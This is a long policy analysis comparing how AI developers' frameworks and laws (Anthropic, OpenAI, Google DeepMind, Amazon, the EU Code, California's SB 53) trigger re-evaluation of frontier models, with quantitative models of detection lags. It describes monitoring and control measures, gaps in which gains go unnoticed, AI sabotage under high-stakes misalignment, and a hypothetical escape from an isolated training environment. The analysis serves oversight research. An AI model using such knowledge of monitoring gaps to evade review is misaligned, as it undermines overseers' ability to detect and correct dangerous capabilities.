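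Suppose a model solves 30 percent of 200 tasks in January, using the methods from its last comprehensive assessment. In March, evaluators try a newly published scaffold and the model solves 44 percent. A 14-point rise is almost certainly not chance, though a rise of three or four points could easily be. According to the developer's scaling curve, a model tested with January's methods would have needed four times the training compute to solve 44 percent. A fourfold trigger for elicitation would therefore require a comprehensive assessment in March, while a six-month clause would not require one until July.

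The hardest part of expressing a gain as training compute is obtaining the scaling curve, because the developer has to know how well a larger model would perform without the new method. Davidson and colleagues could often find such a model because they studied techniques that researchers had tried on fairly small ones. The developer of the world's most capable model has no larger one to compare it with, so it has to extrapolate. It could measure the gain on an older model instead, but the result might be too low because some techniques work only on sufficiently large models. A simpler rule would skip the conversion and set the trigger in percentage points on the tasks themselves, but the developer would then need to decide what a rise of 14 points means for safety.

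Once a model solves nearly all the test tasks, its score can hardly rise, so the set has to include tasks well beyond the model when testing begins. Biology and cyberattacks need separate scores, because a technique may help with only one of them. The developer must keep the tasks secret, or somebody may fine-tune a model on the answers. Evaluators also have to test each method with a stated amount of computation. Otherwise they cannot tell whether a higher score comes from a better method or more computation.

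The computing cost would be modest. If a plain attempt at each of the 200 tasks costs $1, a full run costs $200, and a method that uses 200 times as much computation costs $40,000. Fine-tuning at 0.1 percent of the training cost adds $50,000 for a model that cost $50 million to train. Repeating this for several methods every month would cost a few million dollars a year at most, though fine-tuning would cost more for a model that was more expensive to train.

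Skilled labour would probably be the greater expense, and Davidson and colleagues did not estimate it. People have to find new techniques, adapt them to dangerous tasks and work out whether a failure comes from the model or a mistake in the setup. The slowest and most informative tests, such as laboratory studies with human participants, are impractical to repeat every month. The monthly score would help evaluators decide when to run those tests, but could not replace them.

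Even a good monthly score would cover only the methods evaluators know. If a criminal group develops a better scaffold and keeps it secret, the score will not change. A developer with a direct measure would therefore still need a deadline for a comprehensive assessment and some margin for unpublished techniques.

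## Which triggers do current AI frameworks and laws use?

In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon re-evaluate a model mainly when they judge that it has become significantly more capable or when they are about to give it to new users. Their frameworks contain no direct measure of elicitation progress and no multiple of effective compute. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's law SB 53 add some deadlines, but they also let the developer decide, at least at first, whether a model has changed enough to need another assessment.

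### The texts in force

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026, the fourth revision since the company rewrote the policy in February. OpenAI still uses its April 2025 Preparedness Framework but is rewriting it. METR quoted the re-evaluation rules of Google DeepMind and Amazon in December 2025, and Google DeepMind updated its framework in April 2026. All four companies have signed the EU Code, which dates from July 2025. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

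| Text | What starts a re-evaluation | Backstop interval | Models used only inside the company | Who decides that the trigger has fired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | The next Risk Report; release of a significantly more capable model; an internal model with significantly greater risks | Six months between Risk Reports | Covered if they pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds | Anthropic |
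| OpenAI, 2025 framework and 2026 posts | A planned release; a large gain in capability; a changed use; a move to the next stage of development or deployment | None | Covered | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | An update with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | None | Large-scale use, once a model reaches certain thresholds for AI research | Google DeepMind |
| Amazon | A major update that could meaningfully enhance capabilities | None | The rule concerns deployed models | Amazon |
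| EU Code | Trigger points that the developer defines; grounds to think that its safety justification no longer holds | Six months for its most capable models, with exceptions | Covered during development, if meant for the market | The developer, supervised by the EU's AI Office |
| SB 53 | Deployment of a new or substantially modified model | Three months, or another reasonable schedule, for summaries of internal-use risk | Covered for large developers | The developer, by criteria it must publish |

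### Anthropic's Risk Reports and the 30-day clock

Anthropic reviews its models on a schedule, publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every model the company offers to the public and describes what the models can do, what safeguards they have and how much risk remains. It must also discuss whether Anthropic believes it has crossed any of its capability thresholds.

Since July, each report describes the situation on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic made this change so that it could write a thorough report without adding very recent developments at short notice. The change also means that a new development can go unreported for longer. Suppose a report with a coverage date of 1 January appears on 31 January, and outside programmers publish a tool on 2 January that makes a released model much more capable. The January report need not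 mention the tool, and the next report is not due until 31 July, almost seven months after the tool was published.

Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of a single model in two situations:

- It releases a model that it determines to be significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.
- It determines that a model in use inside the company could pose risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analysed for them. It then has 30 days to publish.

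High-stakes misalignment here means that an AI system with wide access and trust might commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Automated research means that AI could replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers. Neither situation applies to the new tool in the example, because Anthropic has not released a new model and the old one is not internal.

Small improvements can add up to a significant one, as under the former fourfold rule, because a release without a public risk analysis does not raise the baseline.

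The only numerical trigger left in version 3.4 is the calendar. The idea of effective compute appears only in a footnote to the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers that threshold crossed if its models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automation. The second test requires, among other things, that the rate of progress double. In the footnote's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase.

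These figures define a dangerous level of capability but not when Anthropic should check for it. Anthropic revised the definition in April and July 2026, and wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". One question was whether a steady rate of progress could hide a large contribution from AI, if progress would otherwise have slowed. Anthropic decided not to count that case as crossing the threshold, because progress might well continue at the same rate rather than accelerate.

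The 30-day period for an internal model starts when Anthropic makes its own determination. Suppose staff start using a new model on 1 March, and within three weeks some of them notice that it completes research projects that its predecessor could not. Management studies the evidence and makes its determination on 1 May. Anthropic can then meet the deadline by publishing on 31 May, 91 days after the model went into use. The rule limits only part of the processing lag and does not limit the detection lag, so a company reluctant to reach a conclusion could delay its determination for as long as it wanted.

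The policy requires a Risk Report to include, at a minimum, any internal model that Anthropic is deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research. This requirement depends less on opinion than the rest of the policy because employees can see whether the company is using a model this way without running a capability test.

The list of risks also limits what can start an early analysis. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, noted in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the February rewrite had removed references to cyber operations. The old policy had kept these under active assessment without making them a formal category. If an internal model became much better at cyberattacks and at nothing else, it would therefore require a separate analysis only if Anthropic thought the gain made sabotage or automated research significantly more dangerous.

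Outsiders can check some of this. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it followed its main procedures. The reviewer could compare the date of a determination with the date of publication, but would probably not assess whether the determination should have come sooner, because the review does not extend to "substantive outcomes". Independent experts must examine a Risk Report only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests it, or if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. At least 200 employees see the full report. They are probably best placed to notice a late determination, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously.

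### OpenAI's covered deployments and its newer stage reviews

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks the company has not already addressed. The framework gives four examples:

- a frontier model that OpenAI plans to release;
- an agentic system, meaning one that carries out tasks over many steps, if it substantially extends what AI can do, even if only employees use it;
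- a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as opening it to fine-tuning;
- a small update or distilled model that turns out to be unexpectedly capable.

"Plausible chance" is a low standard, which is appropriate for deciding whether to investigate. But the framework sets no maximum interval between re-evaluations. OpenAI promises in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to reassess safeguards if new evidence emerges, but somebody has to find that evidence and bring it to the company's attention. According to OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees management's decisions on these questions.

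In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, it did so because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined there and much of the document dated back to 2023. A framework meant to give early warning of danger is less useful once models have reached its highest level. No replacement seems to have appeared by the end of November, but OpenAI has issued new rules in separate posts.

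One of these rules uses an existing model as its threshold. OpenAI monitors all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools for models at least as capable as Sol, one of its earlier models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). After OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might have Critical cyber capability, it extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. Staff can picture a named model more easily than a multiple of effective compute, but they still need a way to decide whether a new model is at least as capable.

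The monitoring also has much shorter deadlines than any framework. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. If the alert suggests a breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity. The deadlines run from an observation that the system records, so a later reviewer could establish whether staff acted in time. The system adds an estimated 20 percent to the cost of the computation it monitors. Monitoring can only detect what a model does, so it would miss any dangerous ability that nobody has yet asked the model to use.

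OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes a different kind of trigger, arguing that developers should produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case of the kind that aviation and nuclear power require, which is an evidence-based argument that an activity is acceptably safe. OpenAI calls such cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

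A safety case rests on specific claims, so evidence against one of them can trigger a re-evaluation. Suppose a developer argues that a training run is safe because the model cannot reach the internet and monitors would catch any attempt. If testers then find a way out of the isolated environment, one of the two claims is false and the developer needs to re-examine the argument, even though the model may be no more capable than before. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Bu writes that OpenAI intends to respond to any finding that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, by immediately starting a plan to pause every affected run.

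The guidelines also change who can stop the work. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report on the safety case, and the training team must answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any one of whom can veto the work. Under the Preparedness Framework, by contrast, management can overrule its safety advisers. No one outside the company has a veto under the guidelines. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning training, not internal or external deployment.

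OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) extends the reviews to deployment. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. This event trigger is hard to overlook because employees know when they are about to receive a new model. It also ensures that a review comes before internal use, whereas Anthropic's 30-day period may start only after use has begun.

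External deployment is the last stage, however, so if a better scaffold later makes a released model more dangerous, OpenAI has to rely on its monitoring, its promise to consider new evidence, or its rule about significant changes in deployment. It is also not entirely clear who examines each decision, because the post says that determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group.

### Google DeepMind and Amazon

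Google DeepMind assesses a frontier model before its first external deployment. It must also assess any later version that has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, until it retires the model or deploys a more capable one. For example, a version that learns to control a computer has a new capability, while one that writes the same kind of software with far fewer mistakes only performs better.

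A developer must already know a good deal about the new version to apply this test. If engineers expect only a small improvement and run only routine benchmarks, they may miss the capability that would have required a full assessment. Amazon partly avoids this problem by re-evaluating deployed models before major updates that "could meaningfully enhance" their capabilities, so it needs to foresee only a possible gain. But a small update that unexpectedly unlocks a dangerous skill might not count as major. OpenAI's list of covered deployments explicitly includes this case.

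Both rules depend on the company updating its model, and neither company sets a maximum interval that would eventually require another look.

Google DeepMind also has alert thresholds, test results that warn that a model is approaching a Critical Capability Level. They determine what happens after a test but do not trigger one. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025), a comparison posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company's rule that internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council must approve the response plan once a model reaches an alert threshold. For the most advanced AI research capabilities, Google DeepMind has extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments. This is narrower than OpenAI's stage review because a model must reach the relevant research threshold before its internal deployment requires a review.

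### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the safety chapter of the Code of Practice details how to meet them. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it must show compliance another way.

The Code separates light tests, such as automated ones, from full assessments. Developers run light tests at trigger points they define themselves. METR quotes the Code's examples of trigger points: time, training compute, stage of development, user access, compute at the time of use, and affordances, which are the tools and permissions a model has. A developer might test every month, after each doubling of training compute, and whenever it connects the model to a new tool. The Code requires the trigger points to be appropriate but gives no figure for any of them, so the developer chooses the numbers.

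A full assessment is necessary before a model goes on the market. The developer must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting the risks would no longer hold. If it later has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification, it must carry out a new assessment. The Code's examples include:

- a material change in what the model can do, through further training, new tools or more computation at the time of use;
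- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems;
- a serious incident or near miss with the model or a similar one;
- better evaluation methods, or other evidence that the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

These conditions cover more kinds of gain than any of the four companies' re-evaluation rules. The last condition applies even if nobody has altered the model or put it to a new use, and it is the closest any of these texts comes to dealing with progress in elicitation.

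Anthropic's 30-day rule requires nothing until the company makes a determination. The Code uses the phrase "reasonable grounds", so a regulator could argue that the evidence gave a developer such grounds in March, even if its managers did not accept the conclusion until May. The AI Office would still need to see the March evidence to argue this. If a deliberate change causes the problem, the developer must finish the new assessment before it puts the changed model on the market. In other cases it has a "reasonable" time, which is less demanding than a fixed number of days.

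For its most capable models on the market, a developer must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It is exempt if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. The second exemption is reasonable because the new model will need its own full assessment. The first is weaker because a developer can be sure that capabilities have not changed only if it has recently tested the model with current methods. A developer that hasn't done so may sincerely report that it found no change. The light tests are therefore important, because they can provide the evidence for or against using the first exemption.

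### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to developers of models that take more than 10^26 operations to train, with stricter duties for "large developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments.

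The statute does not specify how large a modification must be to require a report. Instead, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough. This is still self-assessment, but outsiders can compare what the company does with its published standard. If two developers made similar updates and only one published a report, the public could look up the reason.

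SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. Williams and Freund describe these summaries as quarterly reports, but three months is only the default, and developers can specify another reasonable schedule in writing. A summary need not involve new testing, so the reporting schedule doesn't necessarily trigger a re-evaluation. If a developer last tested an internal model in January, its April summary could repeat the January findings.

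SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer fails to follow its published framework. This gives companies a reason to keep their commitments, but also a reason to word them vaguely. A broken promise to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute would usually be easier to prove than a broken promise to test after "significant" increases.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written documents separate from their voluntary policies to meet their legal duties. Anthropic says it does not design its Responsible Scaling Policy to satisfy every obligation it faces. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also distinguishes legal compliance from the company's own approach. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that this framework calls for updates if a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations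 raise risk, and that the company formally reviews the framework at least every 12 months. The annual review covers the framework's rules and does not guarantee that OpenAI will retest any particular model. Because the documents are separate, a company could probably also depart from its better-known voluntary policy without violating SB 53.

Both legal systems still use numerical thresholds, but mostly to determine who has to comply. Under the AI Act, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. Once a model has crossed either threshold, that threshold doesn't trigger another review, however much the model improves.

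### What the move to judgement gains and loses

Anthropic began moving away from fixed measures before it rewrote its policy in 2026. In October 2024, it dropped its prespecified evaluations and instead required a positive argument that each model was sufficiently far from the policy's thresholds. It explained that predefined tests could miss emerging risks or be stricter than necessary, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. Anthropic kept the fourfold compute trigger for deciding when to test, and only later replaced that with judgement too.

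Judgement allows a developer to respond to gains that effective compute measures poorly, without converting them to a common unit. Evaluators can also consider how people use the model. If an internal assistant starts to run research projects on its own, its weights may be the same as before, but a mistake or sabotage could do more harm. AI companies increasingly face such cases before release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that progress has outpaced several risk management practices and that risks now emerge during development.

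OpenAI's handling of Astra is evidence that judgement can also lead a company to accept an inconvenient conclusion and delay its own work. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning on models it intended to deploy, and put its largest planned training run on hold, because it could not rule out the Critical level and because of the July incident at Hugging Face. However, OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny at the time, so the case is weaker evidence of how a company would treat an internal model that nobody outside had heard of.

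When a trigger depends on a company's judgement, there is no clear date on which the duty to act began. Anthropic could report in 2024 that its evaluations were three days late, but nobody could show that a determination that a model is "significantly more capable" was late. The more a company leaves to later judgement, the less it specifies in advance. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about OpenAI's 2023 framework, counted it as a strength of such policies that they make safety measures depend on test results "in a prespecified way".

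The public lost little from this change, because it could never check Anthropic's fourfold trigger. Only the company had the scaling curve, the test text and the results. The number was more useful to people with access. An employee or auditor could ask for the calculation and, if it gave a multiple of 4.3, for example, show that the company had to do a comprehensive assessment. With the phrase "significantly more capable", the same person can only offer an opinion, which management can dispute with its own.

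Anthropic could restore some of the old verifiability without restoring the old multiple. For example, it could promise a written determination within 14 days after it starts to use any new model internally, even if it concludes that the risks have not grown. An auditor could check the date. If the model later proved more dangerous than Anthropic had concluded, the written reasons would help show whether the mistake was honest.

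Williams and Freund report an argument from Anthropic that complicates the case for strict triggers. Under the old policy, crossing a threshold could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. If a determination leads only to a published analysis, the company has less to lose by making it, so it may make determinations earlier and more candidly. The comparison with biosafety makes this plausible, since an investigator who may lose a project by reporting a result also has a reason to keep quiet. But the softer policy would also allow Anthropic to publish a frank account of a serious risk and then continue as before.

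Williams and Freund first reacted somewhat negatively to the rewrite but became more positive after studying it. They value the reports on internal models, which no other frontier company provided in such a structured way. They also think being honest about constraints is better than retaining promises that a company won't follow. Their main remaining complaint about transparency is that it still depends largely on self-reporting, so for now Anthropic "will effectively be grading its own homework". This objection is stronger against the new policy than the old one, because a vaguer standard makes it easier for Anthropic to judge itself generously. Anthropic has since given the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review, which only partly answers the complaint.

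### A proposed return to numbers

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use perplexity to set shared safety limits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text and is equivalent to the cross-entropy loss that developers use to estimate effective compute. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports the logarithm of perplexity for several models on OpenAI's main test set, where a lower figure means better prediction.

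| Model or range | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 |
| The model that began to resolve open mathematics problems | About 0.76 |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | About 0.68 to 0.70 |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit that none will cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. According to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), the industry standard would specify the first limit and the milestones developers must reach before exceeding it. This rule would be much stronger than the old compute triggers, which only required a test.

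The measurement would also have to be precise, because OpenAI expects transformative new abilities from the drop from 0.76 to 0.70, which is smaller than the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Pachocki acknowledges that developers use different test sets and training data, that perplexity does not correspond directly to particular tasks, and that written reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. A limit on perplexity alone, like one on effective compute estimated from pretraining loss, could leave a developer free to make a model far more dangerous by other means.

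Outsiders also cannot repeat the calculation to verify it, because OpenAI measures perplexity on held-out text from its internal code. If OpenAI published the text, other developers could train on it and obtain misleadingly good scores. An independent body could keep a secret test set and measure every company's models, but it would need access to those models during training.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI recommends using perplexity "alongside other evaluations" and accepts that applying shared standards will require some judgement. It suggests that the first threshold should concern monitorability, or how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour. Perplexity could then determine when developers need to produce evidence, and people would still decide whether the evidence is good enough.

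*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a separate American proposal, would take classification away from the companies. It objects that they now decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. Federal agencies would instead define hazard levels for AI, modeled on nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels, and put independent examiners inside the companies. Government control would remove the conflict of interest, but it can be slow. The latest review of the select agent list took about ten times as long as the six months the agencies would have to publish the first hazard levels. The examiners might matter more than the levels, because they could see evidence of a gain in capability while the company was still deciding how to classify it.

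## How much can capability grow before each design responds?

If AI capability keeps doubling every four months, as one recent measure suggests, it can nearly triple between six-monthly reviews and grow 64-fold between reviews two years apart. An event trigger can prompt an earlier review, but the benefit depends on how regularly hazard grows and how much of that growth the trigger detects.

### Steady growth

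A simple model of scheduled review needs five assumptions:

1. Capability is a single quantity that doubles every d months.
2. Reviewers measure it correctly every T months.
3. A new classification takes effect L months after the measurement behind it, where L is the processing lag.
4. Safeguards match the measured capability exactly, with no margin.
5. Nothing except the calendar starts a review.

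Just before a new classification takes effect, the old one rests on a measurement that is T + L months old. Since that measurement, capability has grown by a factor of

2^((T + L)/d)

| Review interval (T) | d = 4 months, L = 0 | d = 4, L = 1 | d = 7, L = 0 | d = 2, L = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7x | 2.0x | 1.3x | 2.8x |
| 6 months | 2.8x | 3.4x | 1.8x | 8x |
| 12 months | 8x | 9.5x | 3.3x | 64x |
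| 24 months | 64x | 76x | 10.8x | 4,096x |

These are the largest gaps in each cycle. The measurement is on average T/2 + L months old, so a six-month schedule with no processing lag typically leaves about a 1.7-fold gap. If growth becomes twice as fast and nobody shortens the interval, the largest gap is squared, rising from 2.8-fold to 8-fold in the six-month case.

Each month of processing widens the gap as much as a month of waiting for the next review, by about 19 percent when d is four months. Cutting a month from processing will often be cheaper than reviewing a month sooner, because it requires no extra tests. Anthropic's Risk Reports have a six-month interval and a coverage date 30 days before publication, so the largest gap is about 3.4 times. If a regulator took as long over AI models as HHS took over its latest select agent review, nearly five years, capability would double more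 than 14 times before the result took effect.

Reviews can be further apart when safeguards have a margin. If the safeguards would remain adequate at m times the measured capability, the longest safe interval is d × log2(m) − L, where d is the doubling time and L is the processing time. With a sixfold margin, a four-month doubling time and one month of processing, reviews can be 9.3 months apart. If the doubling time falls to two months, the interval falls to 4.2 months.

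### Which doubling time to use

The four-month figure comes from METR's measurements of task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR measures length by how long a human expert takes, not how long the model works.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, METR's original plot showed this length doubling every four months. METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about seven months from its original data, from 2019 to 2025, so the four-month figure presumably describes recent models. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, or about 4.3 months.

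The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, including attempts that failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Errors in the horizons matter less here because the formula uses only the doubling time. Even so, a doubling time 10 percent shorter would raise the gap after 12 months from a factor of 8 to about 10, and METR's estimate of the doubling time changed by about a fifth when it changed its tasks.

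Treating every doubling as an equal step is also questionable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises almost in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed 30 minutes long ago, so this casts more doubt on the historical trend than on the current one. METR also warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's evaluations in November, adding much longer tasks.

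OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the task length they could manage at a success rate of about a quarter to a third more than doubled in seven months.

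Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that growth has been much slower by a stricter standard. Naam estimates that AI systems succeed 80 percent of the time only on real research tasks that take people up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI or 9 minutes at Google. At OpenAI, Naam finds that this length grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart imply. Naam's and METR's findings can both be correct because they concern different success rates. The rate that matters depends on the hazard, since an attacker who can retry easily needs only occasional success, but one who would be caught after a single mistake needs a model that rarely makes one.

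Naam also puts the extrapolated task length at 33 times the length in OpenAI's data. That gap is about five doublings, so at four months per doubling it would delay a given level of real-world ability by 20 months. Growth between two reviews would be smaller only if the growth rate were also lower, as Naam argues it is.

Task length is a poor measure of hazard. METR's suite is mostly self-contained software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a computer can score. METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, but at different levels, and it expects time horizons across economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Models are also weaker at tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

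Hazard can also stay almost flat through several doublings and then rise sharply. Suppose an attack would take an expert 40 hours and a model's horizon is 5 hours when its developer classifies it. The first two doublings may add little danger because the model still fails to complete most of the attack. If each doubling takes four months, the third brings the model's horizon to 40 hours 12 months after the classification.

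METR's trend compares successive models, so it indicates how much more capable a developer's newest model may be than the last one assessed. It doesn't track changes in a single model over time. A model already on the market has fixed weights and usually becomes more capable in steps, when somebody finds a better way to use it.

### When a compute trigger fires

If effective compute grows g-fold a year, it reaches m times its starting level after 12 × ln(m)/ln(g) months. Anthropic's figure of ninefold growth a year combines a threefold gain in compute with a threefold gain in algorithms. This figure is an example and not a forecast, so the table also shows other rates.

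| Yearly growth | Months to 2x | Months to 4x | Months to 6x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (training compute alone) | 7.6 | 15.1 | 19.6 |
| 9-fold (Anthropic's example) | 3.8 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| 16-fold | 3.0 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| 65-fold (1.9 times the pace of the example) | 2.0 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| 81-fold (double the pace) | 1.9 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

At ninefold annual growth, effective compute would have risen only threefold by the six-month deadline in Anthropic's 2025 policy, and would have reached the policy's fourfold threshold about seven weeks later. The deadline would therefore have triggered the assessments. Compute would have reached the threshold before the deadline only if growth exceeded 16-fold a year, or if one unusually large training run produced most of a year's growth at once.

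Growth at Anthropic may since have passed that rate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR investigated the company for 11 weeks and estimated that its models' scores on an internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the earlier pace was ninefold a year and each point on the index represents an equal multiple of effective compute, the new pace is 9^1.9, or about 65-fold, a year. A fourfold trigger would then fire after about four months, or 2.7 to 5 months across the confidence interval, which is always before the six-month review.

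A measured trigger therefore has a clear advantage over a fixed schedule when progress speeds up. It fires sooner without anyone amending the policy, whereas a six-month interval that was adequate last year may now be too long.

The choice of measure still matters, because METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. A trigger based on a fourfold increase in training compute alone would not have fired any sooner, since compute growing threefold a year would still take 15 months to quadruple. Only a developer that also measured algorithmic efficiency well would have seen the change.

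METR's estimate is hard to check. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam attributes much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public record to the company catching up with its competitors. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. METR credits AI assistance with most of the acceleration. For setting a review interval, the rate of improvement matters more than its cause, because models that improve twice as fast outgrow a classification twice as fast. The cause would matter more for predicting whether the faster pace will last.

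### Gains that arrive suddenly

A doubling time makes little sense for most pathogens, because a virus may stay the same through years of experiments and then become more transmissible in one of them. The useful quantity in such cases is the detection lag.

Suppose a gain is equally likely at any time between scheduled reviews, and every review detects any gain that has occurred. The mean detection lag is then T/2, and the longest is T. If a trigger catches a share q of the gains at once and scheduled reviews catch the rest, the mean falls to

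(1 − q) × T/2

If a university's biosafety committee renews 300 approved projects every three years, the longest period that NIH has proposed, the mean lag without a trigger is 18 months. If investigators promptly report 60 percent of gains, the mean falls to 0.4 × 18, or 7.2 months. The committee could achieve the same mean without reports by renewing every project every 14.4 months, but it would have to carry out 250 renewals a year instead of 100.

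| | Renewal every 36 months | Renewal every 36 months, with reports of 60% of gains | Renewal every 14.4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean detection lag | 18 months | 7.2 months | 7.2 months |
| Longest detection lag | 36 months | 36 months | 14.4 months |
| Gains undetected for over a year | 67% | 27% | 17% |
| Renewals each year | 100 | 100 | 250 |

The two designs with equal means carry different risks. With the trigger, most gains are detected immediately, but unreported ones go undetected for 18 months on average and up to three years. If the harm from a wrong classification grows quickly, for example because a laboratory sends samples to other laboratories, the committee may prefer more frequent renewal despite the extra work.

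If investigators take a month on average to recognise and report a gain, the mean lag with the trigger rises from 7.2 to 7.8 months.

The same formula applies when somebody publishes a tool that suddenly makes a released AI model more capable. A six-month schedule gives a mean lag of three months, and adding a trigger that immediately catches half of such tools would cut the mean lag to six weeks.

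### Missed gains and false alarms

Reviewers sometimes fail to detect a gain. Adding a trigger to the earlier formula for imperfect tests, where p is the chance that one review detects the gain, gives a mean lag of

(1 − q) × T × (1/p − 1/2)

If renewals happen every three years and each detects a gain half the time, the mean lag is 54 months without the trigger and 21.6 months with it. The trigger still removes 60 percent of the lag, which is more months than before because the schedule is less reliable.

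This result assumes that renewals detect unreported gains as easily as reported ones. They probably do not, because the same investigator writes the report and fills in the renewal form. Suppose a renewal would detect two thirds of the gains that investigators report anyway, but only a quarter of those they do not report. A first renewal would still detect half of all gains on average, but the trigger would now cut the mean lag by only 30 percent, from 72 months to 50.4. A trigger and a schedule work much better together if they draw on different evidence.

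Triggers also produce false alarms. Suppose that at the same university, hazard rises in three projects a year and investigators report 60 percent of these cases, or 1.8 a year on average. They also send in 15 false alarms a year. With the 100 renewals, the committee conducts about 117 reviews a year, far fewer than the 250 it would need to achieve the same lag by schedule alone. If each report takes as much work as a renewal, false alarms would have to reach about 148 a year, nearly one for every two projects, before frequent renewal took less work.

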